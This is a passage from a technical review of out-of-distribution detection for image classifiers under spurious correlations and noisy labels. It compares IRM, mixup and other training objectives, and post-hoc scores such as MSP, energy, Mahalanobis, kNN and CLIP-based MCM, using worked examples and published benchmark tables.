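The theorem shows that confident errors exist, but not that they are frequent. In the example, $s$ has mean 1 and variance 1 on waterbird backgrounds. If empty scenes have the same backgrounds, about 10% of them have $s \geq 2.30$, which gives a confidence of at least 0.99. Only about one in 6,400 has $s \geq 4.61$, which gives a confidence of at least 0.9999.

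However, a detector can fail even when confidence isn't extreme. The typical empty lake scores 0.88, which is higher than the bird on the wrong background. FPR95 depends on how the scores of empty scenes compare with the lowest ID scores, and the theorem doesn't cover that comparison.

It also depends on having few environments. Suppose a third set of photographs comes from park ponds with plenty of open water and few reeds, so that the waterbird mean is (1.0, −0.75). The mean of $s$ is then 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and its best weight is 0 instead of 2. Only $s$ satisfied the constraint in the first two environments, and it fails in the third, so the classifier has to ignore the background.

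Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the general version for linear representations. If the number of training environments, E, is greater than the number of spurious features, $d_e$, then under mild conditions every representation that satisfies the constraint ignores the spurious features. Otherwise, a representation can satisfy the constraint while keeping $d_e + 1 - E$ independent combinations of them. With two environments and 100 spurious features, it can keep 99 combinations. A photograph's background probably has many more than two dimensions.

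The extra environments also have to differ in the right way. A third location with a mean of (0.6, 0.8), midway between the coast and the marsh, would again give $s$ a mean of 1 and exclude nothing. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones. In their linear model, the amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of a measure of how much the spurious features shift between environments, so halving this measure quadruples the data needed. This holds provided that the shifts cover every spurious direction. In their simulations, increasing the measure from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of invariant features correctly identified from 20% to 100%.

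Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which the data are varied enough to identify the invariant features but, under a hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can find them. Invariance does not guarantee good predictions either. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple setting in which IRM chooses an invariant classifier that generalises worse than another one.

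For non-linear networks, having enough training environments no longer guarantees that IRM removes the spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that drops these features for inputs close to the backgrounds seen in training and keeps them everywhere else. Its IRMv1 penalty is tiny when there are many spurious features, so training would do little to rule it out. In a sufficiently different environment, the classifier behaves just like ERM. For detection, this failure would matter mostly for OOD inputs with unfamiliar backgrounds, because the representation drops the background features of a lake like those in the training set.

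### The environments in the experiment

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2023) gives a simpler explanation for the Waterbirds and CelebA results. Ming and colleagues used the spurious feature to define the environments, so all the water pictures formed one environment and all the land pictures formed the other. Predicting well on the water pictures then doesn't restrict what the classifier does on the land pictures.

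This can go badly wrong, as in the earlier worked example. At r = 0.9, the bird contributes 2 to the log-odds and the background contributes 2.20. A bird that looks like a waterbird has probability $\sigma(4.20)$ = 0.985 of being one on water and $\sigma(-0.20)$ = 0.45 on land. The ERM classifier already gives these probabilities, so it is the best possible classifier in each environment and its IRMv1 penalty is zero.

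A classifier that ignored the background would give 0.88 on both water and land, which is too low on water and too high on land. The best final classifier on top of the bird features therefore differs between the two environments, so the full IRM constraint rules out using those features alone. With these environments, IRM allows the classifier that uses the background and excludes the one it was meant to find. The IRMv1 penalty happens to be zero for both classifiers, because the errors on the two kinds of bird cancel out, so IRMv1 selects the one that uses the background, which has the lower training loss.

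ID accuracy is consistent with this explanation. On Waterbirds, IRM's accuracy fell from 96.5% at r = 0.5 to 94.7% at r = 0.9, much as ERM's did. If IRM had made the network ignore the background, a stronger correlation should have lowered its accuracy less than ERM's.

Lemma 2 doesn't describe this experiment either. In the model, each environment contains both classes with opposite average backgrounds, but in the experiment every picture in an environment has the same kind of background. The results would look the same if the lemma were false, so they don't test it, although Ming and colleagues write that their results align with the theory.

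Zhang and Ranganath find similar problems with the other objectives. Ming and colleagues define the groups for GroupDRO as combinations of class and background, which would give the minority groups more weight. But Zhang and Ranganath point out that the code library Ming and colleagues built on requires every class to appear in each environment, so the groups were actually the two backgrounds. Reweighting water and land pictures doesn't change the share of waterbirds within each, so the background predicts the label as well as before. DANN seeks features that reveal nothing about the background, but because the background and the label are correlated, those features must also lose information about the bird.

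Newer work still makes the same choice of environments. *Peel, Don't Whack* runs IRM with the background as the environment on Waterbirds and with gender on CelebA, so a weak IRM result there would also be little evidence against the method. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, states that nobody has to label the shortcut, but that its association with the label has to vary between environments.

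A fair test would use environments that each contain both backgrounds, for instance with r = 0.8 in one and r = 0.9 in the other, and measure detection on empty scenes. No such test appears to have been published. The papers from 2025 and 2026 include related experiments, but not this one. Zohrabi and colleagues compare their detector with 11 post-hoc scores in their main experiments but don't include IRM. Zhou and colleagues train with IRM and GroupDRO on Waterbirds and CelebA but measure only classification.

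### Ignoring the background and noticing that the bird is missing

Even perfect invariance might not be enough for detection. A classifier that ignores the background uses the bird to classify the picture, but it still only chooses between two kinds of bird, while detection requires identifying pictures that contain no bird.

Ming and colleagues illustrate the ideal case with OOD inputs that lie exactly on the decision boundary and get a probability of 0.5. But a real network computes its bird features for every picture, and a rock or a branch may look slightly like one of the two kinds of bird.

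Suppose the evidence about the bird is a single number with mean 1.83 for waterbirds and −1.83 for landbirds, and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A classifier that uses only this number gets 96.7% of the birds right, which matches the accuracy of IRM on Waterbirds at r = 0.7. If empty scenes all had the value 0, detection would be perfect. If their values had mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1, FPR95 would be 75% and AUROC 82%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, FPR95 would be 52%. These figures hold for MSP, and for the energy score if the two logits are plus and minus half the log-odds.

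The 75% and 82% are close to the 72.4% and 81.3% that Ming and colleagues measured for IRM. The match is partly luck, since the spread of the empty scenes is invented. But it means high error rates on empty scenes don't prove that a classifier uses the background. It may also explain why ERM detected spurious inputs so poorly even at r = 0.5.

*Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction between invariant representations and those that are also informative. In its example, an input consists of three numbers. The first two are equal for every normal input, and the third records the environment. A representation that keeps only the first number is perfectly invariant, but it maps the normal input (1, 1, 1) and the anomaly (1, 2, 1) to the same value, so no detector that uses it can separate them. Likewise, a network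 that kept only the difference between a duck's bill and a finch's beak could classify birds well but be unable to detect that a picture contains neither.

Zohrabi and colleagues isolated the effect of the score. They represented each class by several prototypes, which are average feature vectors for subgroups of its training images, and scored test inputs in two ways. One score was the distance to the nearest prototype. The other applied softmax to the distances, which measures how much closer the input is to one class than to the others. Both scores used the same features and prototypes, so any reliance on the background in these was also the same. The softmax score was much worse at detecting spurious OOD inputs, and the gap was larger on the two-class datasets than on those with 24 and 100 classes.

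### Where invariance has helped

Zhang and Ranganath argue that robustness to spurious correlations does improve detection if the training method actually produces that robustness. As part of their nuisance-aware training, they weighted the training examples so that background and label were no longer correlated. On Waterbirds at r = 0.7, the AUROC of the energy score rose from 82.1% to 86.9%, a larger gain than any objective achieved in the earlier comparison.

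They call the difference statistically significant, but it is borderline. Both figures have standard errors of about 1.6 points over four runs, so the difference is 2.1 times its standard error, and an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.08. They found that absolute results varied drastically with the random seed used to generate the Waterbirds images, but reweighting improved output-based detection on every version they tried. The method requires information about each image's background, or at least a stand-in such as the outer border of the picture.

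IRM can do better at classification than its detection results suggest. Zhou and colleagues report that, when the spurious correlation was strong, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68% for ERM, 74% for IRM and 79% for GroupDRO. On CelebA, the figures were 76%, 82% and 85%. When the correlation was removed, the three methods were within three points of each other on both datasets.

On these two datasets, the second setting differs mainly in having a weaker correlation, which also helps ERM, although Zhou and colleagues present it as having more diverse environments. On their coloured digits, IRM beat ERM by 7 points in worst-group accuracy even when the environments were identical, although by their own theory invariant features can't be identified from identical environments. Some of IRM's advantage must therefore come from something else, such as a general regularising effect of the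 penalty.

The most encouraging result comes from anomaly detection, where the training set contains only one class. Carvalho and colleagues added a penalty that makes the features of normal images follow the same distribution in every environment. They tested it with six anomaly detectors on Waterbirds, with one type of bird as the normal class and the other as the anomaly. The training set had 3,498 birds on land and 184 on water. The paper calls these birds waterbirds, but the counts fit the dataset's landbirds. The penalty raised AUROC by 5 to 15 points and brought performance on water backgrounds nearly back to the level on land.

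This penalty directly discourages any trace of the background in the features, so it makes sense to use the background as the environment. IRM only discourages features whose relationship with the label changes between environments. Carvalho and colleagues also tried pretraining the features on a separate labelled task with an invariance method, and they name IRM as an example of such a method. They found that this worked less well with the best anomaly detectors.

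CDANN has a similar aim to the successful penalty, yet it barely helped in the experiments by Ming and colleagues. One possible reason is that the energy score uses only the logits, while most of the anomaly detectors compare features directly. The anomalies also differed, since every picture in the tests of the successful penalty contained a bird of one type or the other. No one has tested whether that penalty would help a detector reject a picture of a lake with no bird.

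## How ERM, mixup and IRM compare when labels are noisy

IRM barely changed detection when almost all the labels were correct. But its penalty can also make individual examples harder to memorise, which could matter more when many labels are wrong. Qiao and Low tested this by comparing IRM's accuracy with that of ERM and mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images. They did not measure detection. Other researchers have measured how mixup affects OOD detection, but without adding label noise.

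### How mixup works

Mixup, which dates from 2017, trains the network on weighted averages of random pairs of examples. If each label $y$ is a vector with a 1 for the recorded class and 0 elsewhere, the blend of examples $i$ and $j$ is

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x_i + (1-m)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = m\,y_i + (1-m)\,y_j$$

Mixup draws a new weight $m$ for each pair from a Beta(a, a) distribution. With a = 0.2, most weights are close to 0 or 1, so the mixture is mostly one image. With a = 1, all weights are equally likely, and with a = 20 they cluster around 0.5.

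If mixup blends a picture of a waterbird on water with one of a landbird on land at $m$ = 0.7, every pixel of the blend is 70% of the first picture and 30% of the second, and the label is 0.7 "waterbird" and 0.3 "landbird". The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network predicts exactly these probabilities. Predicting "waterbird" with 99% confidence would give a loss of 1.39.

Mixup blends the backgrounds in the same proportions as the birds, so it leaves the spurious correlation in place. It dilutes each wrong label but spreads it to more training examples. If a meadowlark labelled "waterbird" makes up 30% of a blend, the blended label is wrong by 0.3 instead of 1. When 10% of labels are wrong, 19% of pairs contain at least one wrong label.

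Blending should also make memorisation harder, because the network rarely sees the same blend twice. In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) trained networks for 1,000 epochs and found that the training loss fell to zero with ERM but not with mixup. This is weak evidence that mixup makes memorisation harder, since the loss on a blended label can't reach zero even for a perfect prediction.

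### Why IRMv1 resists memorisation

For an example with recorded label 1 and logit $f$, let $s = \sigma(f)$ be the network's confidence in that label. The gradient of the ERM loss with respect to $f$ is $s - 1$, which is always negative, so gradient descent keeps raising $f$ whether or not the label is correct.

IRMv1 adds a penalty of weight α on the squared gradient with respect to the scale of the logits. For one example, that gradient is $(s-1)f$, so the full objective is

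$$-\log s + \alpha\,(1-s)^2 f^2$$

Its gradient is the ERM gradient multiplied by

$$1 + 2\alpha f(1-s)(fs-1)$$

This agrees with the derivation in Qiao and Low's appendix. With α = 10, the factor is negative when $f$ is between about 0.11 and 1.09 (confidence between 53% and 75%), so training lowers the network's confidence in the recorded label instead of raising it. At $f$ = 0.5, for example, the factor is −1.6. The upper limit of this range rises with α and approaches 1.28, where $fs = 1$. If α is below about 3.8, the factor is never negative.

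The penalty is therefore zero at $f = 0$, peaks at $f = 1.28$ and then falls back towards zero. With $α = 100$, the peak is 7.8, while fitting the label from $f = 0$ reduces the loss by at most 0.69. Once an example is past the peak, fitting its label more closely no longer raises the penalty. Qiao and Low acknowledge that a network that has memorised every label also satisfies the objective.

The formula is correct for one example, but the real penalty squares the average gradient over a whole environment. If $G$ is the average of $(s-y)f$ in that environment, the factor for an example with label 1 becomes

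$$1 + 2\alpha G(1-fs)$$

When $G$ is zero, changing the scale of the logits would not lower the loss, and the penalty's resistance disappears. When the network is underconfident, $G$ is negative and the penalty can lower $f$ for examples where it is below 1.28. When the network is overconfident, the penalty can lower $f$ for examples where it is above 1.28. It treats correct and wrong labels alike in both cases. Qiao and Low conjecture that only patterns shared by most of the data overcome this resistance, but the formula for one example does not prove this.

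V-REx can limit memorisation in a similar way. It multiplies the gradient from each environment by $1 + 2\alpha(R^e - \bar{R})$, where $\bar{R}$ is the average loss across environments. With α = 100 and losses of 0.30 and 0.32, the factors are −1 and 3, so training raises the lower loss. This can undo memorisation that is faster in one environment, but not memorisation that is equally fast in both.

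ERM and mixup have no such brake. GroupDRO has none either, although its focus on the worst group tends to slow memorisation at first.

### Coloured digits: a clear advantage for IRM

The coloured-digit experiment in which ERM's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 39.5% also included the other objectives. It suits IRM well because colour matches the class at r = 0.9 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, so both contain examples that go against the correlation. The last two columns give the share of wrong training labels that the network reproduced. All figures are percentages.

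| Objective | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy, 10% noise | Accuracy, 25% noise | Wrong labels fitted, 10% noise | Wrong labels fitted, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.1 | 77.8 | 39.5 | 31.7 | 74.5 |
| Mixup | 97.3 | 82.3 | 24.7 | 22.1 | 77.7 |
| GroupDRO | 97.3 | 84.5 | 48.3 | 15.7 | 54.5 |
| IRM | 96.8 | 86.5 | 73.2 | 16.6 | 26.8 |
| V-REx | 96.7 | 84.1 | 57.8 | 16.6 | 41.2 |

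At 25% label noise, IRM's accuracy was 34 points higher than ERM's. This lead was nearly four times its standard error, even though IRM's results varied widely over the three trials. At 10% noise, IRM's lead over ERM was about twice its standard error, and its lead over mixup could be due to chance. Mixup beat ERM at 10% noise but had the lowest accuracy at 25%.

The share of wrong labels a network fits is an imperfect measure of memorisation, because a network that predicts from colour also fits any wrong label that happens to match the colour. However, a run with four times as many training steps at 25% noise supports the same ranking. IRM and V-REx still avoided severe memorisation, while ERM, mixup and GroupDRO did not.

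Methods that use information about environments do not always outperform ERM. At 25% noise, CORAL, which matches feature statistics across environments, and Fish, which aligns gradients across environments, reached only 37% to 38%, slightly below ERM. Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients, reached 67.6%.

Qiao and Low also chose the training settings using a validation set from the test distribution, where colour is misleading. This probably helps IRM, whose penalty has little effect unless its weight is well chosen, but few developers have such a validation set.

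### Photographs: the advantage disappears

For photographs, Qiao and Low used ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. The first three rows below give worst-group accuracy on datasets with a spurious correlation. The other four give average accuracy on test images from a new domain, which is a new visual style for PACS and OfficeHome, a different photograph collection for VLCS, and a new wildlife-camera location for TerraIncognita. The noise rate is 10%, and all figures are percentages.

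| Test | ERM | Mixup | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, four environments | 61.4 | 56.9 | 58.8 |
| Waterbirds, two environments | 64.6 | 61.8 | 63.3 |
| CelebA, two environments | 65.4 | 64.6 | 62.4 |
| PACS | 82.0 | 83.6 | 80.4 |
| VLCS | 75.0 | 75.5 | 74.6 |
| OfficeHome | 62.2 | 63.9 | 61.2 |
| TerraIncognita | 52.1 | 53.2 | 48.3 |

Of ERM, mixup and IRM, ERM did best in all the tests with a known spurious correlation, and mixup in all the tests on new domains. V-REx beat ERM on both two-environment datasets, with 66.6% on Waterbirds and 69.9% on CelebA, but at 25% noise it came last on CelebA. The paper gives no clean-label results for the new domains, so mixup's lead there may reflect better generalisation and be unrelated to noise.

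Qiao and Low's earlier point that pretrained networks memorise less helps to explain these results. On the two-environment version of Waterbirds at 10% noise, IRM fitted 27% of the wrong labels, compared with 28% for both ERM and mixup. IRM's penalty made almost no difference because there was so little memorisation to prevent. Early stopping probably contributed too.

The two environments also seem to have been too similar. Each contained half of the majority images, but the first had a third of the minority images and the second had two thirds. Based on the group counts, r was about 0.97 in the first and 0.93 in the second. For a classifier that uses only the background, the IRMv1 penalty would be less than a third of what it is at r = 0.9 and 0.8. In the four-environment version, each environment is one of the four groups and contains only one class, so IRM can't compare how well the background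 predicts the label in different environments.

The Waterbirds results with noisy labels are also strangely low. With four environments, average accuracy for every objective was about 92% with clean labels, 62% to 64% at 10% noise, and 50% to 51% at 25% noise, which is no better than chance. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, ERM still averaged 89.3% with noisy Waterbirds labels. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the difference, because the networks had fitted only about a third of the wrong labels at 10% noise. Small differences between the objectives on this dataset mean little until someone explains these figures.

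None of these experiments included a detection score, but the AUROC identity from the section on wrong labels allows a rough estimate from the accuracies. If AUROC were 92% on correctly classified inputs and 50% on errors, the digit results at 25% noise would give an overall AUROC of 81% for IRM and 67% for ERM. Under the same assumption, IRM and ERM would differ by less than a point on Waterbirds at 10% noise. But IRM also changes the network's confidence, so both assumed values could change.

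### Does mixup improve detection?

Early results suggested that mixup improves out-of-distribution detection. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on STL-10, a ten-class photograph collection, and used MSP as the detection score. Mixup raised AUROC from 80.6% to 83.3% on ImageNet classes absent from the training set and from 73.3% to 95.9% on images of random noise. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark paper, also lists mixup among the simple methods that performed very well.

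*RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite and pointed out the disagreement. In a large residual network trained on CIFAR-10, mixup raised accuracy from 96.1% to 97.0% but lowered AUROC on all three OOD datasets: from 88.6% to 83.2% on CIFAR-100, from 96.0% to 87.5% on house numbers and from 86.4% to 84.0% on Tiny ImageNet. Because accuracy improved, extra ID errors can't explain the drop in AUROC.

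Two other studies found limits to blending images. *Observations on K-image Expansion of Image-Mixing Augmentation for Classification* (2021) tested networks on ImageNet-O, a set of OOD images that classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence. A network trained without blending detected these images better than one trained with mixup or CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021) found that blending ID images helped detect OOD inputs that closely resembled the known classes but rarely helped with more distant ones.

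Comparing the scores separately explains much of the disagreement. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without mixup and tested them on six OOD datasets. The table gives average AUROC in per cent.

| Score | Without mixup | With mixup | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.1 | 84.4 | −3.6 |
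| Energy | 88.7 | 73.4 | −15.3 |
| ODIN | 87.3 | 66.4 | −21.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.6 | 91.3 | +1.8 |
| kNN | 91.3 | 93.8 | +2.5 |

The three output-based scores got worse and the two distance-based ones improved slightly. On house numbers, the energy score's AUROC fell from 85.4% to 55.4%, while kNN's rose from 93.5% to 96.0%.

Using features does not guarantee this protection. fDBD, which combines the features with the network's output, fell from 76.3% to 20.5%, far below chance. It had also done badly on several datasets without mixup, so there may be a problem with this particular setup. *One Model, Many Behaviors* found fDBD to be one of the more stable scores across its 56 ImageNet networks.

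That study confirms the pattern on a larger scale. Averaged over 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets, FPR95 was 42.1% for the standard network, 52.9% with mixup and 58.9% with CutMix, although both methods raised accuracy. Strong blending narrowed the range of the highest logits and compressed the features, so ID and OOD scores overlapped more. Scores based on distances or feature statistics worsened less. The study used Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD software, which counts OOD inputs as positives, so its FPR95 values may not be comparable with those in earlier sections.

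Other blending methods can also work with distance-based scores. *Informed Mixing* (2025) reports that its own method, GradMix, raised AUROC by more than three points when the detector rejected inputs far from every known class.

### Why the scores react differently

According to Pinto and colleagues, mixup makes ID and OOD inputs harder to separate because the network almost never sees an unblended image during training. It learns to predict softened labels for every input, so its predictions have high entropy on ID and OOD inputs alike.

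Lower confidence can be an improvement, because ERM networks tend to be overconfident and moderate mixup reduces this. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Thulasidasan and colleagues measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 2.3 points for ERM and 1.9 for mixup with a = 0.4. With a = 1, the gap grew to 10 points because the network had become underconfident. On ImageNet, *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports a gap of 3.6 points for the standard network and 20.4 for the one trained with mixup.

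But lower confidence doesn't improve detection unless it changes the order of the scores, and detection can get worse even as calibration improves. Thulasidasan and colleagues also recalibrated an ERM network by dividing its logits by a constant. Its predictions on ID inputs were then well calibrated, but AUROC on the unseen ImageNet classes fell from 80.6% to 56.2%.

A ten-class example with invented numbers shows why the energy score can lose more than MSP. An ERM network gives a clear ID picture a top probability of 0.999, and mixup lowers this to 0.90. Both networks give an OOD picture a probability of 0.45 for each of two classes. In every case, the other classes share the remaining probability equally, and each picture's logits average zero.

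| Score | ID picture, ERM | ID picture, mixup | OOD picture, either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Energy | 8.20 | 4.06 | 3.67 |

Mixup shrinks the MSP gap between the ID and OOD pictures from 0.55 to 0.45, but the energy gap from 4.53 to 0.39. With one-hot labels, the ERM loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit grows, even when MSP is already close to 1, and this helps the energy score. Softened labels remove this effect. A small variation between pictures can then reverse their order on the energy score but not on MSP.

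ODIN has a similar weakness. At a high temperature, its score depends mainly on the gap between the top logit and the average logit. In the example, mixup lowers this gap from 8.19 to 3.95 for the ID picture and leaves it at 2.87 for the OOD picture.

The Mahalanobis and kNN scores don't use the logits, so softened predictions affect them only through the features. Mixup may help these scores because it trains the network to treat a blend of two classes as something in between. An unfamiliar image that resembles both classes may then land between their clusters, away from the training examples. The compression seen in the ImageNet networks works against this, and no experiment described here separates the two effects.

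Pinto and colleagues propose RegMixup, which adds the ERM loss on unblended pictures to the mixup loss, so the network can be confident about real pictures and uncertain about blends. RegMixup also works with much stronger blending. The best values of a were 10 and 20, which give weights close to 0.5, so the blends look like neither original and act as a rough substitute for OOD inputs. AUROC rose to 89.6% on CIFAR-100, 96.7% on house numbers and 90.2% on Tiny ImageNet, all above ERM. On ImageNet, *One Model, Many Behaviors* measured an average FPR95 of 45.9% for RegMixup, which recovers about two thirds of what mixup lost but is still worse than standard training.

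### Combining mixup with wrong labels

None of these detection studies added wrong labels, so the combined effect on detection has to be inferred. Mixup could help by reducing memorisation, as it did on the coloured digits at 10% noise. Less memorisation should mean fewer ID errors and less distorted features, which would benefit the kNN score in particular.

Mixup also has a drawback for MSP, because it squeezes the scores together, as uniform noise does. In the earlier ten-class example, 40% uniform noise reduced the top probabilities of an ID and an OOD input from 0.95 and 0.60 to 0.57 and 0.38. If the network learned to predict as though every picture were 75% itself and 25% a random other picture, these values would fall further, to 0.45 and 0.31. With the same random estimation error as before, the ID input would score higher than the OOD input 85% of the time, compared with 92% without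 mixup. Mixup would improve MSP here only if it reduced the estimation error by more than a quarter.

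## Which score to use, and on which features

Mixup made output-based scores worse but not distance-based ones, and flawed training data have much the same effect. A developer who can't repair the data or retrain the classifier can still change the score and the features it uses. The best default is the kNN distance, computed on the features of a pretrained network not fine-tuned on the flawed data. It does very well on Waterbirds, and wrong labels can't change it. But on CelebA it is little better than guessing, and on a task with 100 classes it usually does worse than MSP.

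### Eleven scores on the same features

The broadest comparison under spurious correlations is the 2025 benchmark by Zohrabi and colleagues. They used a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50 to compare 11 post-hoc scores on five datasets. Three of the datasets have two classes: Waterbirds at r = 0.9, UrbanCars, and a version of CelebA at r = 0.9 with blond and non-blond hair as the classes and gender as the spurious feature.

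The other two datasets have many classes. Animals MetaCoCo contains 26 kinds of animal photographed in eight kinds of setting, and each test holds out two of them as OOD inputs. The last uses 100 ImageNet classes. Its OOD inputs are photographs that show only a spurious feature, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird, and that ImageNet classifiers consistently assign to the associated class.

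The table gives AUROC as a percentage for six of the scores. AUROC is the safer measure here because the benchmark uses parts of the OpenOOD software, which counts OOD inputs as positives when computing FPR95.

| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals (24 classes) | ImageNet (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 62.3 | 46.0 | 38.5 | 79.7 | 83.1 |
| Energy | 62.0 | 45.4 | 38.4 | 79.9 | 80.6 |
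| ViM | 79.6 | 50.4 | 60.7 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 90.2 | 57.8 | 91.8 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 59.4 | 33.6 | 47.4 | 81.9 | 68.8 |
| kNN | 98.6 | 54.5 | 91.1 | 79.7 | 77.4 |

ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how far the features depart from the main directions of variation in the training set.

Averaged over the five datasets, kNN reached an AUROC of 80.3%, Mahalanobis 72.2% and MSP 61.9%. This ranking depends heavily on the choice of datasets. MSP did better than kNN on the two with many classes, averaging 81.4% against 78.6%. The ranking also depends on the metric. On the ImageNet classes, kNN had a lower AUROC than MSP but a slightly better FPR95 (70.4% against 74.1%).

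Zohrabi and colleagues repeated the benchmark with nine networks besides ResNet-50. On average across the five datasets, kNN beat MSP with all ten networks, and Mahalanobis beat kNN with three. On the 100 ImageNet classes, MSP beat kNN with eight of the ten, so that result isn't specific to ResNet-50.

Mahalanobis depends much more on the network. With ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network, it reached 88.4% on the animals and 89.7% on the ImageNet classes, compared with 62.9% and 58.4% with ResNet-50. Zohrabi and colleagues suggest that the Mahalanobis covariance estimate may overfit. A shortage of training images can't be the main reason for the low ResNet-50 scores, because Mahalanobis did far better with that network on Waterbirds (4,795 training images) than on the animal dataset (more than 31,000 images in total).

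### Why the number of classes matters

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and K classes have K − 1 independent differences. With two classes, MSP therefore reduces a picture to one number, its position between "waterbird" and "landbird". A picture of a lake with no bird gets a position too, and MSP can't take the missing bird into account even if the features show this clearly. The energy score also uses the overall level of the logits, so it has two numbers, still very few compared with ResNet-50's 2,048 features. With 100 classes, the logits of an unfamiliar picture can be unusual in many more ways.

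The relative Mahalanobis score has the same limitation, although it uses the features. It is the distance to the closest class minus the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the ID data. If the features are rescaled so that the covariance within each class is the identity matrix, both distances contain the same term for any direction in which the class means are equal, and the subtraction cancels it. Only the K − 1 directions that separate the class means affect the score.

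With two classes, there is one direction, and the score did about as badly as MSP on Waterbirds. With 24 classes, it had the highest AUROC of the 11 scores. But with 100 classes it fell well behind MSP, so the number of directions doesn't fully explain how well the score does.

### An earlier comparison on trained networks

Ming and colleagues compared five scores in 2021, using ResNet-18 networks trained on the flawed data itself. The first three columns give AUROC (%) on spurious OOD inputs, and the last gives it on non-spurious ones. The ColorMNIST correlation is 0.45 for each colour, which appears to correspond to r = 0.9 as defined here.

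| Score | ColorMNIST, 0.45 per colour | Waterbirds, r = 0.7 | CelebA, r ≈ 0.8 | Waterbirds, non-spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.8 | 79.2 | 68.2 | 92.3 |
| ODIN | 78.8 | 81.0 | 75.2 | 93.5 |
| Energy | 86.7 | 81.0 | 82.0 | 92.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.7 | 82.7 | 83.1 | 99.5 |
| Gram | 96.9 | 87.3 | 68.6 | 99.7 |

Feature-based scores detected almost all non-spurious OOD inputs. On Waterbirds, FPR95 fell from 47.5% with MSP to 0.8% with Mahalanobis and 0.7% with Gram matrices.

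The gains on spurious inputs were smaller and less consistent. Mahalanobis beat energy by less than two points on Waterbirds and CelebA, well within the variation between runs, and its FPR95 on CelebA was worse than energy's (78.8% against 71.3%). In Ming and colleagues' results, the Gram score helped more than Mahalanobis on both ColorMNIST and Waterbirds, although they single out Mahalanobis as the score that helped most on spurious inputs. On CelebA, the Gram score was no better than MSP.

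Energy had an AUROC of 82.0% on CelebA in one study and 45.4% in the other. These results are not comparable, because the 2021 study used grey and non-grey hair as the classes, a lower r and a smaller network trained on the portraits.

### Frozen or fine-tuned features

When Zohrabi and colleagues varied r on Waterbirds, they also found that fine-tuning the network generally worsened detection of spurious inputs, most of all for feature-based scores.

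A plausible reason is that the training loss rewards only features that help separate the two labels. It rewards using the background if that predicts the label, but it does not reward keeping information that distinguishes a bird from an empty scene. The standard pretrained ResNet-50 learned its features from ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include dozens of kinds of bird, so its features already contain much of the information a detector needs on Waterbirds.

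Comparing the two studies gives the opposite result for the energy score. At r = 0.9, its AUROC on Waterbirds was 69.4% with the frozen ResNet-18 and 79.8% with the ResNet-18 that Ming and colleagues trained. The difference is only about twice its standard error, and the studies differ in other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that the result on fine-tuning holds for every score and training procedure.

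Fine-tuning may also help when the pretrained features carry little information about the classes. ImageNet has no classes for hair colour, and on frozen features Mahalanobis reached only 57.8% on CelebA, compared with 83.1% on the network trained to recognise grey hair. When Ming and colleagues plotted that network's features, the bald men lay between the two hair-colour clusters and partly overlapped them. Training had apparently arranged the portraits by hair, so the bald men stood out somewhat. The benefit of fine-tuning remains a guess here, because neither study compared frozen and fine-tuned features on the same CelebA task.

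A developer can use different features for classification and detection. A fine-tuned network can assign the classes while a frozen one supplies the features for the detection score. This requires running both networks on every picture.

### CLIP and text prompts

Using CLIP is another way to avoid the flawed training set. Its image and text encoders map pictures and phrases into the same space. The 2022 paper *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* proposes a CLIP-based score called maximum concept matching (MCM) and tests it on Waterbirds with the empty scenes from the 2021 study. MCM turns each class name into a text prompt, measures the cosine similarity between the picture and every prompt, applies softmax to the similarities and takes the highest value. It uses no training images or labels from the task, so neither r nor the training set's noise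 rate can affect it.

Zohrabi and colleagues collected the published Waterbirds results for such methods. MCM has an AUROC of 98.4%, and CMA, a later method that adds neutral prompts unrelated to any class, has 99.0%. The paper's own prototype method, SPROD, also reached 99.0% with CLIP's image features and no text. CMA and SPROD are tied if the paper's table, which lists CMA at 99.01%, is right, but the main text gives CMA 98.62%, a figure the table assigns to another method.

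Gaps this small mean little, because published results for MCM vary much more. The papers that introduced two later methods, NegLabel and CoVer, report 93.3% and 90.3% for MCM on Waterbirds. MCM's result can therefore differ by eight points depending on the test.

MCM's high result is also surprising. If the only prompts were "waterbird" and "landbird", the score would depend only on the difference between two similarities, the same weakness that limited MSP. When Zohrabi and colleagues applied softmax to distances between CLIP image features, detection became considerably worse. It isn't clear from the published figures why softmax does so little harm in MCM.

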